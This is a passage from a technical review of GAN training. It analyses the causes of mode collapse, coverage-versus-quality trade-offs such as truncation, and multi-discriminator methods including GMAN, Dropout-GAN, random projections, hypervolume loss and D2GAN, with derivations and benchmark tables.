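|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1/λ² | infinite | 0.693 |
| Jensen-Shannon (minimax loss) | 1/(2λ(1 + λ)) | 0.216 | 0.216 |
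| Reverse KL | 1/λ | 0.693 | infinite |
| Softened reverse KL (non-saturating loss) | 1/(2(1 + λ)) | 0.131 | infinite |

Shannon and colleagues checked their result by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of a narrow cluster and a wide one. They updated the discriminator, a small network, five times for each generator update. After 4,000 generator updates, the Gaussian was close to the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence under the minimax loss and close to the minimum of the softened reverse KL under the non-saturating loss. The two losses therefore have the same solution only when the generator can match the data.

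Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou had derived an equivalent formula, reverse KL minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in 2017. They took the minus sign to be a fault that pushes the two distributions apart. Hong, Hwang and colleagues agree in *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017), and attribute unstable training to the conflict between the two terms. Shannon and colleagues point out that this expression equals 2·KL(½p + ½q || p), which has its minimum where q equals p. Both formulas give 0.262 for M. Although the loss favours quality over coverage, it doesn't push a generator away from a perfect match.

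### How training loses modes

Against a fixed discriminator, as the first section explained, the generator does best to put every sample on the point with the highest score. If ℓ(x) is its loss on a sample at x, the total loss is an average:

generator loss = ∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx

This formula is linear in q, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged. Both log(1 − D) and −log D fall as the score rises, so switching between them does not move the best point.

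In the toy example, the optimal discriminator against M gives A a score of ⅓ and B a score of 1. The generator's best response is to move every sample to B. Once the discriminator has adapted, A scores 1, and the best response is to move everything back. A generator that always made its best response would alternate between the two halves of the data and never produce both at once. Real updates are much smaller, but Goodfellow shows a generator cycling around a ring of clusters in the same pattern.

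In the theory of GANs, this outcome does not occur because the discriminator responds last. The only solution is then for the generator to match the data distribution, where the objective V is −log 4.

If the generator responds last, the discriminator's best choice is to give ½ to both A and B. V is again −log 4, but every way of dividing the samples between A and B gives the same loss, and M does as well as the real data. The game therefore has the same value in both orders, but M is ruled out only when the discriminator responds last.

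Even this equality depends on V being linear in q and concave in D. Hong and colleagues note that for networks the two orders generally have different solutions. They explain that practical training can resemble the wrong order because bringing the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update would take too much computation, so practitioners train it for only a few steps. The generator then responds to a partly trained discriminator and concentrates its samples wherever that discriminator currently gives the highest score.

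If the order is at fault, accounting for the discriminator's future updates when training the generator should help. Unrolled GAN does this by simulating several of those updates and passing the generator's gradient back through all of them. Goodfellow reports that ten steps or fewer noticeably reduce the number of missing modes, although bringing the discriminator to its optimum would take tens of thousands. This is good evidence that the order matters, because unrolling leaves the objective unchanged. However, unrolling does not solve the quality problem. In the previous section's grid test, most of Unrolled GAN's samples were poor even though it captured nearly every mode.

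Minibatch features, another remedy, remove the linearity. They let the discriminator compare each sample with the others in its batch, so it can classify a batch of near-copies as generated even if each copy is convincing. The loss of one sample then depends on the rest of q, and putting all of q's mass on one point is no longer the best response. According to Goodfellow, this reduced mode collapse enough that other defects, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts, became the most obvious.

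The single-point argument applies to one discriminator. With several, it depends on the rule that combines their losses, which the next section examines.

### Is the divergence to blame for mode collapse?

Goodfellow argued in 2016 that it is not, for two reasons. The first is that GANs often produce fewer modes than their generators have the capacity for, which reverse KL would not encourage. Reverse KL penalises samples that fall outside the data, not variety within the data. As the share of samples on B rises from 0 in M to 0.11 in model U from the previous section and ½ in the data, reverse KL falls from 0.693 to 0.347 and then to 0. A generator that can produce B without producing junk would lower its reverse KL by doing so.

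Goodfellow's other reason is that changing the divergence did not stop mode collapse. The f-GAN framework can train a GAN on an approximation of any f-divergence, and f-GANs trained with forward KL still produced sharp images from only a few modes. Goodfellow concluded that mode collapse comes from a defect in the training procedure.

A generator can drop modes even under forward KL. M's forward KL is infinite, but M has no samples on B, so the term that makes it infinite never contributes to an update. The gradient is unreliable even before a mode disappears completely. Goodfellow notes that in the forward-KL version of the game, nearly all of the gradient comes from the few samples with the highest scores.

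The f-GAN evidence has a weakness, however. The f-GAN paper also suggested a non-saturating generator update, which Shannon and colleagues show makes a forward-KL GAN minimise reverse KL instead. Any experiment that used this update therefore provides little evidence about forward KL. Goodfellow's first reason does not depend on these experiments and seems the stronger of the two.

On the other side, Shannon and colleagues think that the softened reverse KL explains the mode-seeking behaviour of many GANs well. They suggest a divergence that penalises missing data more heavily for anyone who wants more diversity. Pantazis, Fasoulakis and colleagues (2020), in *Cumulant GAN*, also treat the divergence as something to adjust when modes are missing. Their loss has two settings, β and γ:

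L = −(1/β) log E_data[ e^(−βD(x)) ] − (1/γ) log E_gen[ e^(γD(x)) ]

The discriminator maximises L and the generator minimises it. With an unrestricted discriminator, β = 0 and γ = 1 give forward KL, and β = 1 and γ = 0 give reverse KL, where 0 means the limit as the parameter approaches 0. If the generator collapses, the recommended response is to raise γ and lower β by the same amount.

On artificial clusters, results ranged from covering the modes to selecting among them, depending on the settings. Pantazis and colleagues attribute the differences to the dynamics of training, since the optimal solution was the same for every setting. The divergence therefore affected coverage by changing the path that training took. The single-point argument also applies to their loss, because against a fixed discriminator the loss is still lowest when every sample is at the point with the highest score.

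Shannon and colleagues also looked for missing modes in StyleGAN, which uses the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty. They plotted the critic's scores for real and generated faces, which estimate log(p/q), so a missing mode should appear as a group of real images with very high scores. They found no such group and no substantial mode-seeking, although the critic easily distinguished most real images from generated ones. The plot cannot show differences that the critic has not learned, but it suggests that a mode-seeking loss does not always lead to obvious gaps in coverage.

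The choice of divergence and the training process probably explain different things. When q is close to p, all f-divergences are nearly proportional to one another, so the choice among them matters mainly when the generator is far from the data. In that case, it can explain why a generator with limited capacity gives up some coverage for quality. It cannot explain cycling, or the loss of modes that the generator could have covered without producing junk, which suggests that those failures come from the training process.

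### Trading coverage for quality after training

Truncation trades coverage for quality without retraining. A GAN normally draws its random input z from a Gaussian. Values near the centre are common in training and tend to give typical images, while values far from it more often give unusual or bad ones. Hard truncation excludes values beyond a limit ψ, and soft truncation multiplies the spread of the inputs by ψ. Neither changes the generator, so truncation cannot add to the set of images the generator can produce.

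Verine and colleagues applied hard truncation to BigGAN models trained on four datasets. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in percent:

| Limit ψ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | FFHQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 / 65.7 | 78.4 / 51.4 | 65.6 / 10.2 | 28.0 / 41.2 |
| 2.0 | 86.8 / 63.6 | 80.8 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 8.7 | 25.8 / 39.9 |
| 1.0 | 88.0 / 53.6 | 84.3 / 37.5 | 76.4 / 4.8 | 21.9 / 35.4 |
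| 0.5 | 87.9 / 45.0 | 83.7 / 28.8 | 81.0 / 4.8 | 21.1 / 29.6 |

The trade-off varies widely. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, the strongest truncation gained 15 points of precision and lost 5 points of recall, although those 5 points were half of the model's already low recall. On CIFAR-10, it gained just over 1 point of precision and lost 21 points of recall. On ImageNet, both measures fell, so inputs near the centre did not give better images there, at least as measured by precision.

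In 2025, Salvy and colleagues found a case in which mild truncation improved measured coverage. For StyleGAN images of bedrooms, lowering the truncation parameter ψ from 1.0 (no truncation) to 0.7 raised both Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage. Lowering it further to 0.5 raised Clipped Density again but reduced Clipped Coverage.

Clipped Coverage gives a real image full credit only if enough generated samples fall near it. The score initially rose as StyleGAN's truncation parameter ψ was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, and this rise was traced to real images in dense regions. At ψ = 1.0, many of these images had too few generated samples nearby. At ψ = 0.7, more of StyleGAN's samples fell in these regions, so the images there received full credit. At ψ = 0.5, many other real images had no generated samples nearby.

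The toy models can reproduce this rise and fall. J has a Clipped Coverage of 0.5 because half its samples are junk. If truncation removed only the junk, the remaining samples would match the data and the score would rise to 1. If further truncation removed B, the result would be M, and the score would fall back to 0.5. The initial gain reflects better proportions among the samples, without any new mode.

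The BigGAN results show the same pattern more weakly. On CelebA, a limit of 2.0 raised the older coverage measure from 0.48 to 0.50 while recall fell by 3 points. The two can move in opposite directions because recall depends on which real images the generator can reach, while coverage depends more on how densely its samples surround those images.

Guidance has a similar effect in diffusion models. It steers each image more strongly towards its class or description during generation. For DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, Salvy and colleagues found that guidance raised Clipped Density from 0.74 to the maximum of 1. Clipped Coverage also improved, because real images that already had generated samples nearby gained more of them, while those with none stayed uncovered.

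### When both can improve

The trade-off between coverage and quality is unavoidable when the generator can't produce a distribution that improves both. This is true of the single Gaussian fitted to two clusters, and of a fixed generator once truncation has removed most of the bad samples and starts to remove good ones. A continuous generator may face a similar limit when the data lie in separate pieces, as a later section discusses.

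Many trained GANs have not reached any such limit. When Verine and colleagues fine-tuned a BigGAN on FFHQ, density rose from 0.52 to at least 0.88 and coverage from 0.47 to at least 0.57 at all five values of λ they tried. Those values ranged from 0.2 to 5 and set very different compromises between the two goals. Trading one goal for the other cannot explain gains in both at every setting, so the original model was not as good as its architecture allowed. Recall, however, fell slightly in every case, from 10.2% to between 8.3% and 9.7%.

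StyleGAN-XL, a different GAN, did far better on the same data, with a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 38.8%, compared with 65.6% and 10.2% for the original BigGAN. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues described in the first section, adding a gradient penalty and an extra loss raised recall about fivefold while lowering precision only slightly. Neither improvement required an ensemble of discriminators.

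Comparing a new method with only an untruncated baseline can therefore be misleading, because a method that raises precision and lowers recall may have achieved no more than truncation would. On CelebA, training BigGAN with λ = 1 raised precision to 81.7% and lowered recall to 36.9%. Truncating the usual BigGAN at ψ = 1.0 gave better results on both measures, 84.3% and 37.5%, without retraining. On FFHQ, however, training with λ = 2 gave a recall of 8.7% at a precision of 81%, while truncation gave only 4.8% at the same precision. To show an improvement over truncation, an ensemble of discriminators should have higher recall than a truncated single-discriminator GAN of equal precision.

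## Several discriminators judging every sample

The simplest multi-discriminator GANs use several discriminators, each of which learns to tell real samples from generated ones across the whole dataset. How a method combines their losses determines whether the generator's best response is still to put every sample on one point.

### GMAN

Durugkar and colleagues introduced the Generative Multi-Adversarial Network (GMAN) in 2016. It has N discriminators, and each plays the ordinary GAN game against the same generator. Discriminator i tries to raise its own objective and ignores the others:

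V_i = E[log D_i(x)] + E[log(1 − D_i(G(z)))]

A high V_i means that discriminator i separates real samples from generated ones well, so the generator wants every V_i to be low. An aggregation rule turns the N values into one loss for the generator:

- The mean gives every discriminator equal weight.
- The maximum uses only the largest V_i, so all the feedback comes from the discriminator that is currently doing best.
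- The softmax is a weighted average of the V_i, with weights w_i = e^(λV_i) / Σ_j e^(λV_j).

The softmax equals the mean at λ = 0 and approaches the maximum as λ grows. Durugkar and colleagues worried that the maximum might be too harsh on a generator that is still poor, and a lower λ makes the ensemble less harsh.

In one version, called GMAN*, the generator sets λ itself. If it minimised only the softmax loss, it would always set λ to 0, because extra weight on the largest V_i raises the loss. GMAN* therefore subtracts a small multiple of λ from the loss, which rewards a larger λ and so stricter feedback.

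To keep the discriminators different, Durugkar and colleagues gave them different dropout rates and numbers of filters, and split each batch among them so that they trained on different examples. The discriminators should still disagree less as they approach their shared optimum.

On CIFAR-10, a GAN with one discriminator had an Inception score of 5.74 ± 0.17. GMAN's scores were:

| Aggregation rule | Two discriminators | Five discriminators |
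|---|---|---|
| Mean (λ = 0) | 5.88 ± 0.19 | 5.96 ± 0.14 |
| Softmax with λ = 1 | 5.77 ± 0.16 | 6.00 ± 0.19 |
| Softmax with λ set by the generator | 5.54 ± 0.09 | 5.96 ± 0.15 |

Five discriminators did slightly better than one under every rule, but the gains were not much larger than the spreads. The baseline also used the non-saturating loss, while Durugkar and colleagues designed GMAN to train with the original minimax loss. Part of the gain could come from this difference in loss.

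The results do not clearly favour any rule. *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs* (Doan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2018) treats the softmax with λ = 1 as the best version of GMAN. *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, says that the plain mean performed best in most cases.

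Durugkar and colleagues also described GMAN as robust to mode collapse, but Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *MGAN* that they had given no experimental results to support this. The Inception scores cannot support it either, because they do not measure coverage separately from sample quality. Precision and recall figures for GMAN came only later, and are reported in the section after next.

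Later papers disagree about whether multiple discriminators help with mode collapse. *Shared Loss between Generators of GANs* (Wang, 2022) states that GANs with multiple discriminators cannot address it, but gives no argument or test. *NitroFusion* (2024), which adapts the idea to one-step diffusion models, credits multiple discriminators with reducing mode collapse and cites earlier methods as support. We can learn more by working out what the generator must do to satisfy each aggregation rule.

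### What the aggregation rule rewards

Suppose the data have two modes, A and B, and there are two fixed discriminators. D1 gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.2, and D2 does the reverse. The generator's minimax loss on a sample is log(1 − D), which is −1.609 for a score of 0.8 and −0.223 for a score of 0.2. The part of V_i that depends on real data is constant here, so the table leaves it out:

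| Generator's samples | Loss from D1 | Loss from D2 | Mean | Softmax (λ = 1) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.916 | −0.500 | −0.223 |
| ¾ on A, ¼ on B | −1.263 | −0.570 | −0.916 | −0.801 | −0.570 |
| Half on each | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.916 |

Under the mean, every mixture of A and B has the same loss, so the generator has no reason to produce both. If D1 scored A even slightly higher, the best response would be to put everything on A. This holds for any number of discriminators, because the mean of several averages over q is itself an average over q:

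mean loss = ∫ q(x) · (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(x) dx

Let ℓ_i(x) be the loss that discriminator i gives to a sample at x. The N discriminators act like one discriminator whose loss is the average of the ℓ_i(x), and some single point always minimises that average.

Under the maximum, collapsing onto A gives the generator a high loss because D2 easily rejects those samples. The even mixture has the lowest loss of any mixture of A and B, and the softmax also favours it, though less strongly. In this example, both rules reward coverage in a way that the mean does not.

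The three rules do not always reward mixing samples between A and B. Suppose both discriminators score a third point, C, at 0.65. Putting every sample on C gives a loss of −1.050 under all three rules, lower than any mixture of A and B gives. C could be a junk point between the modes that neither discriminator has learned to reject.

Even when the rule rewards mixing, the generator still has to find the second mode. When all samples are on A, the gradient of the maximum comes only from the slope of D2 around A, which might not point towards B.

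Any such rule can also require only a limited amount of variety. Each possible sample x has N losses, one from each discriminator, which form a point in N-dimensional space. The generator's losses are the average of these points, weighted by how often it produces each sample, so this average lies in their convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages). Carathéodory's theorem states that any point in this hull is a weighted average of at most N + 1 of the original points, so a generator that produces at most N + 1 different samples could have the same losses.

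If any generator attains a list of N losses, a generator with only N + 1 distinct outputs can attain the same list. Both then have the same loss under every aggregation rule that depends only on those N numbers.

Against N fixed discriminators, a generator needs at most N distinct outputs to minimize the mean, maximum or softmax of their losses. Lowering all N losses by the same amount lowers each of these, so the best list of losses lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the lists that single outputs produce. There, Carathéodory's theorem requires at most N points instead of N + 1. With one discriminator, this gives the familiar single point. With five, a generator that produces only five images can do as well as any other.

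This limit applies only while the discriminators stay fixed. During training, they learn to reject whatever the generator overproduces, so an ensemble can still lead the generator to produce many more than N different outputs. But a single discriminator also keeps learning, so experiments are needed to show whether several discriminators lead to more variety than one.

### Averages and adaptive weights in practice

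Plain averaging has failed completely in at least one test. In *microbatchGAN*, Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2020) trained a generator with eight discriminators on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters. They summed the discriminators' losses, which equals averaging them apart from a constant factor, and the generator collapsed onto one cluster. With ten discriminators on images, they saw slight variety, but only after many iterations.

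Doan and colleagues got a better result on a grid of 25 clusters, with one training run per method:

| Training | Modes found | High-quality samples |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator | 17 | 88.0% |
| Three discriminators, plain mean | 20 | 93.4% |
| Three discriminators, adaptive weights | 25 | 92.9% |

Here the plain mean improved both coverage and quality. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. Mordido and colleagues gave all eight discriminators the same small network and used the minimax loss. Doan and colleagues proposed using discriminators of different strengths and trained with the non-saturating loss.

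Doan and colleagues gave more weight to discriminators against which the generator was improving faster. After each step, they measured how much the generator's update had raised each discriminator's score, kept a moving average Q_i of these gains, and set the weights in proportion to e^(λQ_i). GMAN's softmax does nearly the opposite, giving the most weight to the discriminator that the generator is doing worst against.

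One explanation for missing modes is that a strong discriminator's score can be nearly flat around the generator's samples, even if it scores data from the other modes as real. A weaker discriminator's score is smoother, so it may still slope towards those modes. The strong discriminator is needed to keep sample quality high.

In one experiment, a generator was trained on only two of eight clusters and then on all eight. It recovered two more clusters with a single three-layer discriminator, and all six missing clusters with three adaptively weighted discriminators of one, two and three layers. This is direct evidence that an ensemble can help a generator out of a collapsed state. It does not show that several discriminators were necessary, because the one-layer discriminator was not tested alone.

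On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues compared the rules over five random seeds, using the best FID from each run. They computed FID with a network trained on CIFAR-10, so the values are much lower than usual:

| Aggregation rule | Three discriminators | Five discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.41 | 3.72 |
| GMAN softmax (λ = 1) | 4.59 | 4.42 |
| Adaptive weights | 3.66 | 3.34 |

A single discriminator averaged 4.80. The mean did better than the softmax, although the softmax, unlike the mean, can reward mixing. The maximum also scored below the mean in GMAN's own comparison on MNIST. The softmax and the maximum seem to lose elsewhere in training whatever they gain by rewarding variety.

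One likely drawback is that a single discriminator can end up supplying nearly all the feedback. Doan and colleagues kept the weights equal during a warm-up period to guard against this. *Sign Language Video Synthesis via Loss-Guided Multi-Expert GANs* (2026), which uses three discriminators, also warns that training can effectively rely on just one, with the other two adding only noise. It therefore ties each discriminator weakly to the average output of all three.

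### Dropout-GAN

For each batch, *Dropout-GAN* ignores each discriminator's feedback to the generator with probability d. If this would leave no feedback, it uses feedback from one discriminator chosen at random. The ignored discriminators still train. The method also splits each batch among the discriminators to encourage them to specialise.

The idea is that the generator cannot rely on satisfying any particular set of discriminators. Its average loss is nevertheless the same as under the mean, up to a constant factor. Each of the K discriminators stays in with probability 1 − d. All of them drop out with probability d^K, and each is then the replacement with probability 1/K. For fixed discriminators, this gives

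expected loss = (1 − d + d^K / K) × the sum of the K losses

Some single point therefore still minimises the expected loss. Any improvement over a plain average must come from the variation between batches, which changes the path of training.

On CIFAR-10, that variation seems to help. These are the lowest FIDs reached within 40 epochs:

| Discriminators | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
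|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106.5 | 103.6 | 103.2 | 103.6 | 104.7 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 93.7 |

One discriminator scored 104.2. Without dropout, ten discriminators did worse than five, and the images showed clear signs of mode collapse for every ensemble size. At a dropout rate of d = 1, the generator learns from one randomly chosen discriminator per batch, and this still did better than using all ten at once. On MNIST, however, two discriminators did slightly worse than one at every dropout rate.

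Mordido and colleagues extended the comparison to four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10, using larger networks. Adding a second discriminator without dropout lowered FID for three of them, for instance from 79.6 to 72.0 with the non-saturating loss. With the minimax loss, the second discriminator raised FID from 70.2 to 74.1. Dropout brought FID down to between 66.8 and 69.4 for all four, so it was more reliable than just adding a discriminator.

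On images, the direct evidence about coverage is weak. *Dropout-GAN* reports an "intra FID", the FID between two random halves of the generator's own output, and treats higher values as a sign of more variety. Both halves come from the same distribution, so with unlimited samples this distance would be zero for every generator. Any nonzero value comes from sampling error, which is larger when the images are more spread out in feature space.

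Intra FID can therefore expose a severe collapse, but it does not compare samples with the real data, so varied but unrealistic samples also raise it. Mordido and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure realism. In their tests, the setting with the highest intra FID produced unrealistic images.

On CIFAR-10, *Dropout-GAN* at d = 0.5 had an Inception score of 5.98 with two discriminators and 6.05 with five. Each was the highest score for that number of discriminators, but they exceeded GMAN's best by only 0.10 and 0.05, which is within the spread.

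### Random projections

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Chakrabarti (2017), in *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections*, gave each discriminator a different view of the images so that the discriminators would not all share the same optimum. Each view was a random linear projection, chosen before training and then kept fixed. In their main experiment, each projection reduced a 64 × 64 colour image to a 32 × 32 image with one channel, which has a twelfth as many numbers. The generator minimised the average of the discriminators' non-saturating losses.

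The projections were mainly meant to stabilize training. A discriminator that receives the full image often learns to reject nearly every generated sample with confidence, and its gradients then become uninformative. One that receives only a projection has less information, so it should take longer to reach that point.

The projections also change what the ensemble can detect. The optimal discriminator for projection W_k compares the densities of the projected data and the projected samples, and the generator reaches its optimum when these match for every projection, which is a weaker condition than matching the full distribution. Suppose the data lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), half on each, while the generator produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), half on each. One discriminator receives only the first coordinate and another only the second. Each receives 0s and 1s in equal proportion from both sources,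 so it gives every sample a score of ½, although no generated sample matches a data point. A third discriminator that receives the sum of the coordinates could tell the two sources apart, because the sum is 0 or 2 for the data and always 1 for the generated samples.

Neyshabur and colleagues proved that enough random projections rule out such errors. If the projected distributions match for K random projections from d dimensions to m, the difference between the two full densities at any point is at most of order

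B · L / K^(1/(d − m))

where B is the radius of the region that contains the data and L limits how sharply the difference can vary. The bound shrinks extremely slowly for images. In the face experiment, d is 12,288 and m is 1,024, so 48 projections lower it by about 0.03% compared with one. Halving it would take 2^11,264 times as many discriminators. Neyshabur and colleagues offer the result only as rough intuition, and it cannot explain why a few dozen discriminators would be enough.

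In practice, the number of projections, and so of discriminators, seemed to matter. On CelebA, a generator trained with 12 discriminators produced faces with subtle high-frequency noise, which diminished with 24 and 48. Samples from a standard DCGAN were best at around 40,000 iterations and then deteriorated, while the generator with 48 discriminators kept improving up to 100,000. On photographs of dogs, 12 discriminators gave realistic textures but no plausible whole animals.

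They judged all of this by eye and reported no score for quality or coverage. The experiments support the claim about stability but did not measure the effect on mode collapse that *NitroFusion* and others cite the paper for.

### Hypervolume training

Albuquerque and colleagues kept the random projections, but instead of averaging the discriminators' losses, they treated them as separate objectives for the generator to reduce together. Multiple gradient descent does this exactly, by finding a direction that lowers every loss at once. On MNIST with eight discriminators, it gave the best FID of the rules they tested, but it had to solve an extra optimisation problem before each update and was about seven times slower than the alternative they proposed.

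That alternative is the hypervolume loss. Write l_k for the generator's non-saturating loss from discriminator k, and choose a number η larger than all of them. The generator then minimises

L = −Σ_k log(η − l_k)

With two discriminators, the two losses define a point in a plane, and the product (η − l_1)(η − l_2) is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at that point and (η, η). Minimising L makes this area as large as possible. With more discriminators, the product is a higher-dimensional volume.

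In the gradient of L, discriminator k has weight 1/(η − l_k), so discriminators with higher losses count for more. Albuquerque and colleagues reset η at each step to δ times the largest loss, with δ slightly above 1. In the earlier example with every sample on A, the losses are 0.223 from D1 and 1.609 from D2. The mean gives D2 50% of the weight, and the softmax with λ = 1 gives it 80%. The hypervolume loss gives it 65% when δ is 2 and 95% when δ is 1.05, so lowering δ toward 1 moves the rule from something like the mean to something like the maximum.

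The hypervolume loss also rewards mixing in that example. With η fixed at 3.22, the rectangle has an area of 4.82 when every sample is on A and 5.30 for an even mixture. But the limit of N outputs still applies, because the loss depends only on the N average losses.

*Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids that limit by computing the hypervolume over a set of samples. It scores each sample on several objectives and measures the region that the samples cover together. A second copy of A would add nothing to the area of 4.82, while a sample on B would raise it to 7.05. Each sample's value therefore depends on the others, so the method rewards variety directly. The method fine-tunes a pretrained generator and does not combine discriminators in an ordinary GAN. *HMAMP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the 2019 loss to the design of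 antimicrobial peptides, with one discriminator for potency and another for damage to red blood cells.

For image quality, the number of discriminators mattered more than the rule. The table averages the best FIDs from three runs on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, again with a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Discriminators | Mean | GMAN softmax | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.66 | 4.11 | 3.87 |
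| 16 | 2.81 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| 24 | 2.32 | 2.10 | 2.06 |

A DCGAN with one discriminator averaged 6.80. Going from 8 to 24 discriminators cut FID by between 37% and 49%, while the three rules differed by only about 11% at 24. The ranking of the rules also depends on the features used. With 24 discriminators, the best hypervolume model beat the best softmax model in the CIFAR-10 network's features, but the softmax model did better in the usual Inception features. At the original image size, 24 discriminators with the hypervolume loss reached an FID of 24.9, against 25.3 for SNGAN, a GAN with one discriminator whose weights are normalised to keep its output from changing too steeply.

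Albuquerque and colleagues also measured coverage, on the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST. The table adds results from Doan and colleagues and the published figures for two GANs with one discriminator. One of these is PacGAN, whose discriminator judges two samples at a time:

| Method | Discriminators | Modes found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 1 | 99 | 3.40 |
| PacGAN | 1 | 1,000 | 0.060 |
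| Adaptive weights | 3 | 1,000 | 0.074 |
| Adaptive weights | 5 | 1,000 | 0.097 |
| Hypervolume | 8 | 777 | 1.115 |
| Hypervolume | 16 | 1,000 | 0.088 |
| Hypervolume | 24 | 1,000 | 0.084 |

The hypervolume rows give the clearest evidence that adding discriminators can improve coverage, because they all come from the same method and are averaged over ten runs. Almost all of the gain came between 8 and 16 discriminators. The KL divergence with 8 corresponds to an even spread over only about 330 modes, compared with more than 900 with 16.

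The jump from DCGAN's 99 modes is harder to interpret, because Albuquerque and colleagues took that figure from earlier work with a different set-up. They also tested only the hypervolume rule on this dataset, so the results do not show whether it covers more modes than a plain mean. PacGAN had the lowest KL divergence in the table, using only one discriminator. That discriminator judges two samples together, which helps it detect near-copies, as minibatch features do.

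The hypervolume results also show that the fixed-discriminator argument explains little about full training. Eight fixed discriminators could never require more than eight distinct outputs, yet the generator trained with eight covered 777 modes. Most of that variety must have come from changes in the discriminators and the generator during training. Albuquerque and colleagues describe the method as trading extra capacity, and the computation it requires, for better quality and diversity, but they did not test a single discriminator of the same total size.

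## Games with two discriminators

D2GAN (dual discriminator GAN) gives its two discriminators opposite tasks, unlike the ensembles in the previous section, whose discriminators all have the same task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed it so that the generator would minimise both forward KL, which penalises missing modes, and reverse KL, which penalises bad samples.

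### How D2GAN works

D1 should give high scores to real data and D2 should give high scores to generated samples. Both can output any positive number, not just a probability. The objective is

J = α E_data[log D1(x)] − E_gen[D1(x)] − E_data[D2(x)] + β E_gen[log D2(x)]

where α and β are positive weights of at most 1. The discriminators raise J and the generator lowers it.

As with an ordinary GAN, it is possible to find the best discriminators for a fixed generator one point at a time. Write p for the data density and q for the generator's density. At a point x, the terms with D1 contribute αp log D1 − qD1. Their slope with respect to D1 is αp/D1 − q, which is positive for small D1, negative for large D1, and zero at D1 = αp/q. The same steps work for D2, so

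optimal D1(x) = α p(x)/q(x)

optimal D2(x) = β q(x)/p(x)

Now put these back into J. The average of αp/q over generated samples is α, because q cancels and p integrates to 1. Similarly, the average of βq/p over real data is β. The logarithms leave the two KL divergences:

J = α · KL(p || q) + β · KL(q || p) + α(log α − 1) + β(log β − 1)

The last two terms don't depend on the generator, so the generator minimises α times forward KL plus β times reverse KL. The minimum is at q = p, where D1 equals α everywhere and D2 equals β.

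### What the weights should do

Nguyen and colleagues expect a higher α to make the generator cover more modes, at the risk of more bad samples, and a higher β to do the reverse. The gradients show why. At a generated sample where p/q = u, the combined divergence has a gradient of strength αu + β with respect to log(p/q). The table compares this with the usual losses, for α = β = 1 and optimal discriminators:

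| Where the sample lies | u | Minimax loss | Non-saturating loss | D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator produces 100 times too much | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Generator matches the data | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Generator produces a tenth of what it should | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 11 |

Like the non-saturating loss, the β part keeps the gradient from vanishing on bad samples. The α part pulls the generator strongly towards regions where it produces too few samples, which the non-saturating loss does not do.

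Combining the divergences does not remove the trade-off for a generator that cannot match the data. When a single Gaussian is fitted to two clusters, as in the earlier example, the combined divergence is 0.46α + 0.94β for the wide Gaussian and 8.3α + 0.69β for the narrow one. The wide Gaussian's is lower unless β is at least about 30 times α, so with equal weights D2GAN would favor the wide Gaussian despite the poor samples it produces between the clusters.

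Nguyen and colleagues varied both weights between 0.01 and 0.2 on MNIST. For a fixed α, results improved as β rose to a certain value, and could then get much worse. They measured this with the MODE score, which adds the label distribution of the training data to the formula for the Inception score:

MODE = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p_train(y) ) ] − KL( p(y) || p_train(y) ) )

However, p_train cancels out when the formula is expanded, leaving exactly the Inception score with an MNIST classifier. This score combines coverage and quality in one number, so the experiment does not show whether α controls one and β the other.

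### One density ratio is enough

The optimal D1 is α times the ratio p/q, and the optimal D2 is β divided by it. A single network that estimates the ratio could therefore supply both. Replacing D1 with αr and D2 with β/r in the objective gives, apart from constants,

α E_data[log r] − β E_data[1/r] − α E_gen[r] − β E_gen[log r]

At each point, the slope with respect to r is (p/r − q)(α + β/r), which is zero only at r = p/q. One discriminator trained on this objective would have the right optimum, and the generator would minimise the same combination of divergences.

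A weighted sum of two f-divergences is itself an f-divergence, and for this combination f(u) = αu log u − β log u. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) had already shown how to train a generator on any f-divergence with one auxiliary network. That method therefore covers the combination, although Nguyen and colleagues distinguish D2GAN from f-GAN by saying that f-GAN considers only a single divergence.

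Other researchers had separated estimating the density ratio from the generator's objective before D2GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (Uehara, Sato and colleagues, 2016) alternates between estimating the ratio and using it to reduce an f-divergence. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) trains one ordinary discriminator and converts its output into a ratio for several different generator losses.

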